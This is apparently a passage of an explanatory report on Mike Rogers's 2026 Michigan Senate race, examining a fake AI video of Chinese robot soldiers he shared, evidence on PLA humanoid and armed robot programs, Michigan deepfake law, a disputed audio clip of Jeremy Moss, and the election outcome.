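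The snow in the robot video is more plausible than it looks. Shortly before the gala, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot walked through a snowfield in Xinjiang at temperatures down to −47.4 °C and traced the Winter Olympics logo. heise online's *Humanoid robot Unitree G1 trudges through ice and snow at -47.4 °C* reports that it wore a thermal jacket and had insulated batteries and plastic covers on its joints. Satellite positioning accurate to a few centimeters guided it, according to *China's humanoid robot becomes first in the world to take 130,000 steps* (Ngo, 2026).

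The robot supposedly took the 130,000 steps in one go. At two steps a second, that would take about 18 hours, nine times the G1's stated battery life, so somebody almost certainly supplied fresh batteries or extra power along the way. The walk is good evidence that a modified G1 can cross snow along a planned route, but weak evidence that one could operate for long without people nearby.

### Movement, navigation and the choice of targets

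A robot soldier would need several abilities that engineers have to develop separately. It would have to keep its balance while it runs, kneels or jumps (agile movement), find its own way through places, including unfamiliar ones (autonomous navigation), and decide whom or what to shoot without a human's approval (autonomous choice of targets).

| Scene in the robot video | Ability it would require | Closest real example by March 2026 |
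|---|---|---|
| A dozen robots run together | Agile movement | More than 20 robots ran through changing formations at the gala, on a flat stage |
| The robots cross snowy ground | Agile movement and navigation | One modified G1 followed a satellite-guided route |
| The robots complete an obstacle course | Agile movement and navigation | Robots vaulted over tables in a rehearsed routine |
| The robots change magazines | Precise control of the hands | Robots caught and spun sticks at the gala |
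| The robots shoot at targets | Weapon control, possibly choice of targets | A four-legged robot fired a mounted rifle, but no confirmed example involves a humanoid |

The video therefore moderately exaggerated how well real robots could move, while its depiction of weapons handling was mostly invented. Rogers's phrase "completely autonomous" went further than the fake footage, in which, by Steinwehr's description, a person gives the order to fire. A drill on a known range also doesn't require a robot to distinguish soldiers from civilians.

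A machine also doesn't need a human shape to choose targets. Drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine already use AI for navigation and targeting, so anyone worried about machines that select their own targets has more reason to look at drones than at humanoids.

Chinese writing leaves humans a role, at least officially. Reuters cites a July 2025 article in the PLA's newspaper, PLA Daily, which discussed how a robot might get permission to fire on a living target after a human had verified the target. In March 2026, the month of Rogers's talk, China's defense ministry said that AI-powered weapons should remain under human control. Such statements are hard to verify, but the PLA may have its own reasons to move slowly. In testimony to a US government commission, Cheung (2025) suggested that the PLA's centralized command structure could delay fully autonomous warfare.

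### Armed robot dogs

The best-documented armed robot in China is a rifle-carrying robot dog that the PLA brought to a joint exercise with Cambodian troops in 2024. Fact Crescendo, summarizing a Guardian report from the time, describes it as a test platform and says that verified tests of Chinese ground robots have mainly involved reconnaissance, bomb disposal and support.

Martina (2026) reported in *How US military funding propelled China's robot dogs* that Chinese state television had shown a modified Unitree B1-series robot accompanying troops on an exercise and firing a mounted assault rifle. In October 2025, Chinese media also showed "Robot Wolf" machines from another manufacturer in mock beach landings. These examples make the general fear of Chinese robots with guns reasonable, but they do not show how many such robots the PLA has or how well the machines would work under fire.

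In September 2023, US Marines ran the same kind of experiment with the same brand, attaching a rocket launcher to a Unitree Go1 so that they could fire it remotely. A military can evidently turn a commercial robot dog into a weapon without the manufacturer's help, which makes it harder to judge Unitree by what soldiers do with its products.

### The PLA's interest in humanoids

The PLA's work on humanoids was mostly research and small purchases. The main steps that Reuters documented were:

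| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The PLA invites bids to supply a humanoid robot, with installation and training |
| June 2025 | The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a PLA institution, holds a robot competition that simulates infiltration behind enemy lines |
| August 2025 | NUDT researchers model an assault on a building by troops and six robots |
| September 2025 | A notice with an NUDT contact address seeks a system for humanoid perception and handling of objects |
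| December 2025 | The PLA's Eastern Theater Command releases an AI-generated montage of robots overwhelming Taiwan's defenses |
| June 2026 | The PLA budgets about $300,000 for a system to collect and label data for humanoids |
| August 2026 | The state-owned arms company Norinco publishes material on Fuxi, a full-size humanoid |

The assault study is the closest of these to the robot video. Its six "combat robots", which could be humanoids, robot dogs or unmanned vehicles, would work in two teams and clear an occupied building room by room. But the researchers assumed equipment they expected to become available in five to ten years. They did not specify the robots' weapons or how the robots would treat civilians.

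The purchases were also small, since $300,000 would buy only about 22 basic G1s. Reuters could not determine whether anyone had filled the 2025 orders. The PLA may have spent far more in secret. Research documents are uncertain evidence of working weapons, as Reuters (2025) pointed out when it examined an earlier set of Chinese military patents.

The December montage, which a real Chinese military command published three months before Rogers spoke, also used AI-generated footage of robot soldiers, including humanoids. If Rogers had seen that video instead, he would have been right about who released it but still wrong to treat it as a demonstration. CSET's *Will China deploy humanoid robots to fight?* (2026), a notice from a Georgetown University research center, mentions China's use of robotics to signal military strength, and such a signal does not require a working robot.

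Shipment figures contradict the claim on X that China had deployed more than 10,000 robot soldiers. Unitree (2026) reported shipping more than 5,500 humanoids to all customers in 2025, so 10,000 would have taken nearly two years of its output at that rate. Chinese companies made about 95% of the humanoids shipped worldwide that year, so the PLA could draw on a large industry if humanoids became useful in combat.

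### August 2026 and robots in policing

Two events in Beijing made the military's interest public. The World Robot Conference began on 19 August 2026 with more than 300 exhibitors, and the World Humanoid Robot Games followed on 22 August with 2,056 robots from 16 countries, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). Some robots at the Games ran the 100 meters faster than Usain Bolt, while others stumbled.

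Two days after the Games ended, PLA Daily urged researchers to move new technology for robotic "combatants" more quickly from laboratories to military training grounds. The article is good evidence of what the military wants. It also suggests that much of the technology was still in the laboratory.

Norinco's Fuxi is the nearest thing to a purpose-built military humanoid in these records. The company lists sentry duty, reconnaissance, patrols and dangerous tasks among its uses, and offers a system for controlling it remotely. Remote control avoids the difficult problem of making a humanoid fully autonomous, but Rogers believed he had seen robots acting on their own.

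Police use of humanoids is further along, though most of it is undramatic. Steinwehr notes that a humanoid patrolled Shenzhen with police officers in 2025, and that humanoids were directing traffic, or training to do so, in cities including Wuhan and Shanghai. At the 2026 conference, companies also showed humanoids for riot control, according to the OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing*. That page is an AI-generated summary of news reports, so it is weak evidence for anything beyond the display of such products.

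### The House committee's letter about Unitree

Ten months before Rogers's talk, members of Congress had raised a related concern with better evidence. On 6 May 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a panel that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked the secretaries of defense and commerce and the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission in a letter to investigate Unitree and consider restricting it. All the committee's members signed, including Haley Stevens, a Democrat who sought the same Senate seat as Rogers (House Select Committee on China, *Trojan Horse Tech*, 2025).

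The letter's footnotes make it possible to see how well its main claims hold up:

| Claim | Support cited in the letter | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| A Unitree robot carried a rifle in the 2024 exercise with Cambodia | A newspaper report | Strong, since state television also showed an armed Unitree robot |
| Unitree sold robots to two universities known for weapons research | Procurement records from 2021 and 2022 | Moderate, since the title of the 2021 record refers to a force-feedback glove |
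| Unitree formed a partnership with Jianshe, a developer of the PLA's "Machine Wolf" | A WeChat post, and an article with "speculation" in its title | Weak |
| Unitree robots contain an undisclosed remote-access service | A report by two security researchers on the Go1 | Fairly strong, but it concerns spying, not combat |

The committee also said that Unitree received government funding and that its founder attended a meeting with Xi Jinping. Those facts show that the Chinese state values Unitree, but it values many civilian companies too. None of the evidence concerns an armed humanoid.

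Unitree says it makes civilian robots, and in 2022 it publicly pledged with American companies not to weaponize robots. Kharon, a firm that researches security risks in business, asked Unitree about its robots' use in Chinese military exercises and received no answer. The television footage doesn't contradict the pledge if the PLA bought a B1 and added the rifle without Unitree's help. Still, if Unitree objected to this, it could say so publicly. Martina also found that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, had listed defense among the possible applications of his research in his 2016 master's thesis.

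The Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies on 8 June 2026, under its legal name, Hangzhou Yushu Technology (WilmerHale, *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List*, 2026). The department cited indirect state ownership and a government support program, according to Ticong's *Pentagon Blacklist Hits China AI Giants Alibaba, Baidu, and Unitree* (2026). These grounds were more bureaucratic than those in the letter. The listing bars Unitree from Pentagon contracts but does not stop it from selling to other American buyers.

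In July, the FCC went further and banned imports of new foreign-made humanoids, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). Heartland Signal had published its story about Rogers ten days after the Pentagon's decision. The story mentioned the committee's letter but not the listing, which gave readers a slightly too reassuring picture of how Washington viewed the company.

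### The UBTECH video

People who know about AI fakes can also mistake real footage for fake. In November 2025, the Shenzhen company UBTECH Robotics released a video of hundreds of its Walker S2 humanoid robots standing in formation, turning their heads together and walking into shipping containers. Brett Adcock, founder and chief executive of the American robotics company Figure, said only the robot in front was real and the rest were computer-generated, citing the reflections of ceiling lights on the robots' heads.

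Ngo (2025) reports in *'It is fake'* that UBTECH replied that the footage was entirely real and filmed on site. The company then released unedited drone footage with the original sound, but Adcock was still not convinced.

UBTECH was probably telling the truth. A continuous drone flight past hundreds of robots is harder to fake than a polished advertisement, and the company was preparing to produce 5,000 industrial humanoids a year. But both videos came from UBTECH, which had an obvious interest in the answer, as did Adcock, a competitor. No independent inspection appears to have settled the matter.

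Adcock builds humanoid robots, so he was far better qualified than Rogers to judge the video, and he examined a specific detail instead of trusting his first impression. Reflections are hard to interpret without knowing the lighting and the shape of each surface. The robots in the footage were going to industrial customers, which shows why numbers alone are a poor guide to military power.

### Whether soldiers would shoot at the legs

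Rogers told the students that soldiers would start by taking out the robots' legs. The experts Reuters quoted did not discuss this tactic, but some of their comments support the idea behind it. Aaron Johnson, a mechanical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, said battlefields challenge robots in unpredictable ways. Juo-Min Chou, of Taiwan's Institute for National Defense and Security Research, said four-legged, tracked or wheeled machines would generally be cheaper and easier to use in large numbers for simpler missions.

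Rogers had identified a real weakness in the legs, though they are not necessarily the best target. A humanoid that loses the use of one leg will very likely fall, but it might still be able to shoot from the ground. A robot dog may be able to limp on three legs. The G1's legs are about 0.6 m long, nearly half its height, but they are narrow and move quickly. Soldiers usually aim at the middle of the body because it is easier to hit, and a bullet there could also disable a robot if it damaged the battery or the computer.

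Legs are also the reason armies want humanoids. Chou said that a robot with two hands and two feet could in theory move around, climb and handle objects, which would be useful in buildings, tunnels and ships. The US Army has started its own competition for "militarized humanoid capabilities", with up to $1.25 million available for follow-on contracts.

Dennis Hong, an engineering professor at UCLA, argued that a robot becomes expendable if losing it saves a human life. An attacker who thinks this way might accept many broken robot legs, especially if each shot revealed where a defender was hiding.

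Malcolm Davis, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thought humanoid robots were not practical battlefield systems in 2026 but could be in five to ten years. Wang Yonghua, of China's Academy of Military Sciences, wrote in November 2025 that movement, perception and intelligence were still unsolved problems, and that humanoids would also have to become cheaper. If those conditions were met, he expected humanoids to "stream onto the battlefield".

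Until then, a military humanoid would probably have to be controlled by a human operator, as Fuxi can be. Soldiers facing one could first try to jam its radio link, which gives armies a reason to want robots that can keep fighting without an operator.

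## How the recording was used in the Senate campaign

From the recording, Rogers's opponents could accurately say that a candidate who laughed at fears of AI had fallen for an AI-generated fake. News outlets added details that matched his words less closely. The opposing party soon shifted its attention to his investments.

### How the reports compare with his words

| Published wording | What Rogers said, or what happened | Fit |
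|---|---|---|
| Rogers "boasted of his AI experience" (Raw Story) | He said he was in a company that uses AI | Overstated |
| The video "later turned out to be AI-generated" (Raw Story) | BOOM and DW had published fact-checks 26 and 23 days before he spoke | Misleading |
| The video "personally terrified" him (Heartland Signal) | He called it "a little terrifying" and "a little scary" | Slightly overstated |
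| He told students "not to worry about A.I." (Heartland Signal) | He mocked the people who were frightening them | Fair paraphrase |

The remark about the company is the only claim to AI experience in the published excerpt. Many American companies used AI by 2026, and Rogers mentioned his to set up a joke. The remark sounds like a boast mainly to someone who already knows he was campaigning on his technology background.

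The word "later" makes Rogers look better because it implies that nobody knew the video was fake when he spoke. Raw Story may only have meant that the video was exposed as fake after it appeared. Raw Story also reported that he reposted the video after DW's fact-check, but it did not date the fact-check, so readers could not tell that it also came before the talk.

### Whether he contradicted himself

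Rogers could joke about AI and still fear Chinese military robots, just as someone can think nuclear power is safe and still fear another country's nuclear weapons. His comment about what "us soldiers" would do to the robots fits this reading because it places the danger on a battlefield.

He was also mocking the idea that AI would kill the students in front of him, and treating that joke as his full position on AI risk is uncharitable.

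A fairer criticism is that Rogers had just complained about people scaring students about AI when he told the students something frightening and false about it himself. He evidently believed the claim, so he was careless rather than hypocritical.

The mistake weakens his claim to technical judgment because he treated a video of unknown origin as evidence of what a foreign military could do, then repeated the claim in public. His failure to spot the fake by eye matters less, since reviewers in the RA-Bench test judged more than half of the Seedance 2.0 clips to be real. But a former chairman of the House Intelligence Committee should know to ask where such footage came from, which requires no knowledge of video generators. Still, a single mistake is weaker evidence about his judgment than a pattern of them would be.

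### Who owns Heartland Signal

Heartland Signal, which describes itself as progressive, also has ties to Democratic politics. Windy City Times (2021) reported that Fred Eychaner, who had given about $100 million to Democratic causes over two decades, was funding its launch. The outlet began in November 2021 with eight full-time and freelance staff to cover Midwestern races before the 2022 elections.

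*Heartland Signal Acquires WCPT/WSBC* (Venta, 2024) reported that Eychaner's company transferred WCPT, a second Chicago station and their studio building to Heartland Signal for $1 in 2024. By then, a nonprofit called Future Now Action was operating the newsroom. It also runs a political advocacy platform called The States Project and a political action committee (PAC), which raises and spends money on elections. *Owner of Chicago Station Buys Twin Cities Progressive Talker* (Ellis, 2026) reported that Future Now Action held 100% of Heartland Signal in March, the month of Rogers's talk.

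An organization with a stake in elections owned the newsroom that published the recording. Its ownership is little reason to doubt the story's most damaging fact, that the video was fake, because readers could check this against DW's article.

### The Democratic response and the story's reach

Joey Hannum, a spokesperson for the Michigan Democratic Party, said in a statement to Heartland Signal that Rogers was "embarrassing himself yet again" by talking about anything other than the cost of living. He also accused Rogers of dismissing people's concerns about costs while getting rich off industries he used to regulate. The quoted words do not mention China, robots or AI. The party apparently found the recording most useful as another example of Rogers being out of touch.

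Hannum's complaint about the subject was also weak, because Heartland Signal published only a short excerpt, which cannot show how much of the event Rogers spent talking about prices.

The campaign did not comment on the recording. It also did not answer The Lever, an investigative news outlet, about Rogers's investments, and did not immediately answer questions from Politico about data centers.

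The story does not seem to have spread far beyond partisan outlets. Heartland Signal lets anyone republish its work for free, but the clearest example of another outlet picking up the story is Raw Story, and both are progressive. MEXC republished Raw Story's article without adding any reporting. Other outlets may have carried the story, and nobody has published a count of how many people heard the audio.

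An AI-generated picture of Rogers with enormous arms got much more attention than the recording. A picture is easier to share than a minute of audio, and the joke needs no explanation. The Michigan Democratic Party's press release *Mike Rogers Campaign Posts “Doctored Image of Him”* lists coverage of the picture by The Detroit News, The Daily Beast, HuffPost, Mediaite and LGBTQ Nation. When Axios reviewed AI in Michigan's elections in August, it mentioned the picture but not the robot video.

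### Rogers's investments in AI

Rogers had more grounds to claim experience with AI companies than his remark to the students suggested. The best-known evidence comes from *The Senate Candidate Who Could Get Rich Off Data Centers*, an article in The Lever based on his financial disclosure. The Michigan Democratic Party quoted it at length in a press release. The party chose the extracts and added the word "corrupt", so the figures deserve more weight than the party's presentation of them.

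The company Rogers mentioned at Oakland University may be Forgepoint Capital, a cybersecurity investment firm, although he had ties to several others. He joined the firm's advisory council months after leaving Congress in 2015, and it took the name Forgepoint Capital in 2018. By 2026 he owned stock in Forgepoint, advised its board and had money in two of its funds. His wife, Kristi Clemens Rogers, a former lobbyist, was on its advisory council. Forgepoint had invested in at least 49 technology companies that use AI.

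The Lever calculated that Rogers held between $1.7 million and $2.6 million in companies that could benefit from faster permits for AI projects and other policies friendly to the industry. The figure is a range because candidates disclose the value of each holding in broad bands.

This category is also broad. Rogers's holding of between $100,001 and $250,000 in a Blackstone real estate trust connects him to data centers much more clearly. Data centers made up 29% of the trust's portfolio, so his share of them would have been worth roughly $29,000 to $72,500. Blackstone was also helping to develop a $16 billion data center near Ann Arbor, Michigan.

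Rogers also raised about $148,000 from donors with investments in AI and data centers, including $34,500 from seven Blackstone executives. El-Sayed's campaign overstated the total as "over $150,000" in the headline of *ICYMI* (Abdul for Senate, 2026), although The Lever had written "nearly" $150,000.

These records show that Rogers would profit if the technology industry grew, but not that his investments determined his policies, since many Republicans without such investments supported the same policies. Still, the records gave his opponents a more serious argument than the robot video did, because a senator votes on rules that affect the value of those investments.

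### From faster permits to a "pause"

In March, the same month he spoke to the students, Rogers endorsed the Trump administration's "National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence". The framework included plans to speed up federal permits for data centers and other AI infrastructure. Rogers told Michigan news outlets that he wanted to make the process easier for AI companies and let local communities decide whether they wanted data centers.

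Rogers held roughly the same position in July. In a television interview quoted in *Republican Mike Rogers backs Michigan data center moratorium* (Cama, 2026), he said that a community willing to put up with a data center should get a "direct benefit" from it. He also wanted rules to protect the electric grid and the environment.

On 20 August he told reporters, "I think we need to take a pause, probably". He then told The Detroit News that he wanted a one-year moratorium on new data centers in Michigan but opposed a federal ban. Cama called this "a massive shift".

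The timing suggests that the election had a lot to do with Rogers's proposal. That week the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee had warned technology companies that data centers were hurting its candidates. Newsweek's *Republicans Turn on Data Centers After GOP Warns of Election Risk* (2026) listed his proposal among the responses to the reported warning. He could also have changed his mind after listening to voters, but that is hard to tell apart from changing it to win their votes.

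State officials in Michigan would have to approve the moratorium Rogers proposed, so he could not vote on it as a US senator. He could vote on federal permits, and he did not say in the published remarks that he had stopped supporting faster ones. One can therefore reconcile his March and August positions, but only by treating federal permitting and the state moratorium as separate issues.

El-Sayed responded on X with a raised-eyebrow emoji. His own position is unclear from the coverage. According to Cama, he had called for strict standards but not for a large-scale moratorium. On the same day, Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) reported that he had called for state and federal moratoriums shortly before winning his primary. If Axios was right, Rogers was moving toward El-Sayed's position but had not gone as far.

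The attacks continued after the change. When Vice President JD Vance campaigned for Rogers in September, El-Sayed's campaign, Abdul for Senate, issued *JD Vance Comes To Michigan To Push Data Centers For Mike Rogers* (2026), which quoted Vance as saying that he did not think data centers were "that controversial". A month earlier, Rogers had proposed to stop building them for a year.

### AI-generated media in other Michigan campaigns

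The picture of Rogers with large muscles began as a birthday greeting. Abby Ronson, who worked for a company his campaign paid, posted it on X. AlterNet's *Ex-GOP rep side-eyed after image of 'buff' version of him goes viral*, which retells a Detroit News story, reports that someone had used AI to alter a news photograph from a 2024 parade.

In their press release, Democrats accused Ronson of trying to "pass off" the altered photo. But her post was tagged "Made with AI," according to AlterNet, so the accusation was unfair. Michigan Democratic Party officials also said that Rogers's campaign responded to the criticism by posting an AI-generated video of him as a professional wrestler. His campaign was comfortable using AI openly for publicity, but that is different from recognizing AI content that isn't labeled.

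Other Michigan candidates used AI in attack ads. *AI campaign ads are here. Is Michigan’s new deepfake law ready?* (Hermani, 2026), published in Bridge Michigan, describes an ad in which Aric Nesbitt, then a Republican candidate for governor, drives a tractor toward Governor Gretchen Whitmer. In another, the Statue of Liberty appears to crush El-Sayed. Nesbitt's ads had the disclaimers that Michigan law requires.

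That disclosure rule is in the state's campaign finance law, and the fine for breaking it is up to $250 the first time and up to $1,000 after that. State officials do not apply it to candidates for federal office, so it did not bind Rogers or El-Sayed, though the legislators who wrote it intended it to cover federal campaigns.

A different law makes some deceptive AI media a crime, and it explicitly includes federal elections. Under Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law*, prosecutors would have to prove all of the following:

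- The person knew that the media falsely represented someone.
- The person distributed it within 90 days before an election.
- The person meant to harm a candidate's reputation or chances, and was reasonably likely to succeed.
- The person meant to change votes by making people believe that the fake speech or conduct was real, and was reasonably likely to succeed.

There is no offense if the media carries a sufficiently clear disclaimer, though someone who edits existing media must also cite the original. A first violation is punishable by up to 90 days in jail, a fine of up to $500, or both. Rogers did not break this law with the robot video, because it depicts no real person and he believed it was genuine.

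The election could also easily be over before someone suing under the law gets a court order to stop the distribution. The plaintiff cannot ask for a preliminary injunction, which would stop it while the case is pending, and a permanent injunction requires clear and convincing evidence that the defendant knew the media was false.

*Questions over AI campaign parodies rise as regulations struggle to control it* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Michigan's AI election law had been used only once, when a state Senate candidate sued over false depictions. The candidate was probably Jason Tunney, a Republican in a special primary in February 2026. Michigan News Source reported that unlabeled videos falsely showed him kissing another man and speaking in front of pro-LGBTQ+ messages. Tunney said the state police were investigating, while the attorney general's office said it was not.

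State Senate candidate Jason Tunney sought $150,000 in damages from a right-wing personality in a lawsuit over a deepfake (MLive, *State Senate candidate Jason Tunney seeks $150000 in damages in deepfake lawsuit*). The section of election law on deceptive media allows injunctions and legal costs but not damages, so his damages claim presumably relied at least partly on another law, such as defamation.

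State officials had also received one complaint under the disclosure rule, about an ad against Bridget Brink, a Democratic candidate for the US House. The complaint, quoted by News From The States, alleged that Michigan Values PAC had used AI to make Donald Trump appear to be holding a folder with her picture on it. The PAC denied using AI. Officials were still considering whether the rule applied to outside groups that spend money on federal races.

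One lawsuit and one complaint are poor measures of how much deception there was. Matthew Bierlein, a Republican legislator who sponsored the AI law, credited it with preventing worse fakes. Scott Babwah Brennen, who directs a technology policy center at New York University, told Jackson he was not sure such laws made much difference, partly because voters typically do not notice disclaimers in ads. Nobody in Jackson's report offers data to settle the disagreement.

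### The recording that Jeremy Moss called fake

Jeremy Moss, a Democratic state senator running for the US House, faced a more damaging recording than Rogers did. In the 25-second clip, a voice identified as his says the entire purpose of his campaign is to make sure America continues to support Israel, and that America is "not our homeland". Moss said the clip was "either stitched and edited together or just a complete fabrication", according to NOTUS's *Michigan Congressional Candidate Says Viral Clip of His Voice Is a ‘Fabrication’*.

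The clip appeared on Reddit in November 2025 but spread widely only after Aisha Farooqi, an opponent in Rogers's primary, posted it on X the following July. An advocacy group then shared it with captions claiming that the speaker called the United States a "pawn", a word that is not in the audio. That post got more than 1.5 million views.

Digital forensics specialists examined the clip for The Washington Post. Goodwin (2026) reported in *The mystery behind an audio clip that helped upend a Senate race* that Hany Farid found no evidence of AI generation and thought the clip did not sound spliced. Its metadata suggested that someone had recorded it on an iPhone. According to Henk van Ess, another investigator, Hive's detector did not flag the clip, and the voice technology company ElevenLabs said its tool did not make it.

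These findings count against Moss's explanation, but they do not authenticate the recording. Neither specialist compared the voice biometrically with known recordings of Moss, so the speaker could have been someone else. They also could not tell who made the recording or what came before and after the excerpt. Moss's spokesperson did not answer when asked whether Moss denied particular statements in the clip. Ethan Baker, Moss's Republican opponent, suggested that Moss might have been objecting to the false captions.

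AI makes a denial like this more believable even when AI wasn't used to make the recording. Suppose every politician denies every embarrassing recording, so that a denial gives voters no information. If voters used to think that 1% of such recordings were fake and now think that 20% are, their confidence that a given recording is real falls from 99% to 80%. Researchers call the denier's advantage the "liar's dividend", though an honest person rebutting a fake recording benefits too.

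Politicians used this tactic before AI voices were convincing. Bridge Michigan's *AI makes it easier to deny reality. Michigan politics are already suffering*, an opinion article, cites Jim Fouts, the mayor of Warren, who said recordings of him insulting women and Black residents had been manipulated. He won re-election anyway. Florida congressman Randy Fine made a less plausible denial in 2026. His office had confirmed he was the man going through a voter's mailbox in a surveillance video, but he later told a reporter that it "might have been an AI video".

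Rogers could have tried the same defense against the recording of him, but it would have been harder to sustain because he had reposted the robot video on LinkedIn.

The Moss clip, which nobody had authenticated, affected the Senate race much more visibly than the recording of Rogers did. On 20 August the streamer Hasan Piker, who had campaigned with El-Sayed, displayed a post about the clip and said that someone would eventually take action against American Jews if they kept presenting themselves as committed only to Israel. Politicians in both parties condemned him. Rogers called the comments "Absolutely DISGUSTING" and demanded that El-Sayed disavow Piker. El-Sayed said that Piker did not speak for his campaign.

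### The result

El-Sayed beat Rogers in the election on 3 November 2026. The next morning, Arama (2026) reported in *Mike Rogers Loses to Abdul El-Sayed in the Michigan Senate Race* that El-Sayed had 52.53% of the vote. That put him at least 5.06 percentage points ahead of Rogers, though later counting could have changed the margin.

Mesa (2026), in *Abdul El-Sayed beats Mike Rogers, becoming first Muslim senator, Fox News projects*, collected the last polls:

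| Poll | Interviews | El-Sayed | Rogers | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | 23 October–1 November | 53% | 42% | 11 points |
| YouGov | 26–29 October | 51% | 47% | 4 points |
| Trafalgar Group | 31 October–1 November | 47% | 46% | 1 point |
| RealClearPolitics average | Several polls | 49.8% | 44.9% | 4.9 points |

These figures show only which candidate people preferred, so they cannot isolate the effect of the recording. That would require something like an experiment in which some voters heard the audio and others did not, and no such study is known. Comparing polls from before and after 18 June would not work either, because Democrats also chose their nominee, the argument over Piker began, and two days before the election Haley Stevens withdrew her support for El-Sayed and endorsed Rogers.

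Rogers was already slightly behind all three Democratic candidates in a TIPP Insights poll published on 1 June, before the recording came out. In November, Democrats won Senate seats from Republicans in Texas, Iowa, Kansas and South Carolina, where voters had little reason to care about Rogers's talk at Oakland University. NPR's *Democrat Abdul El-Sayed defeats Republican Mike Rogers in key Michigan Senate race* (2026) emphasized El-Sayed's appeal to anger over the cost of living and corruption.

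Each voter who switches between the two candidates changes the margin by two votes, so the recording would have had to move more than 2.5% of all voters from Rogers to El-Sayed to account for a 5.06-point lead by itself. That is very unlikely for a story with so little known coverage.
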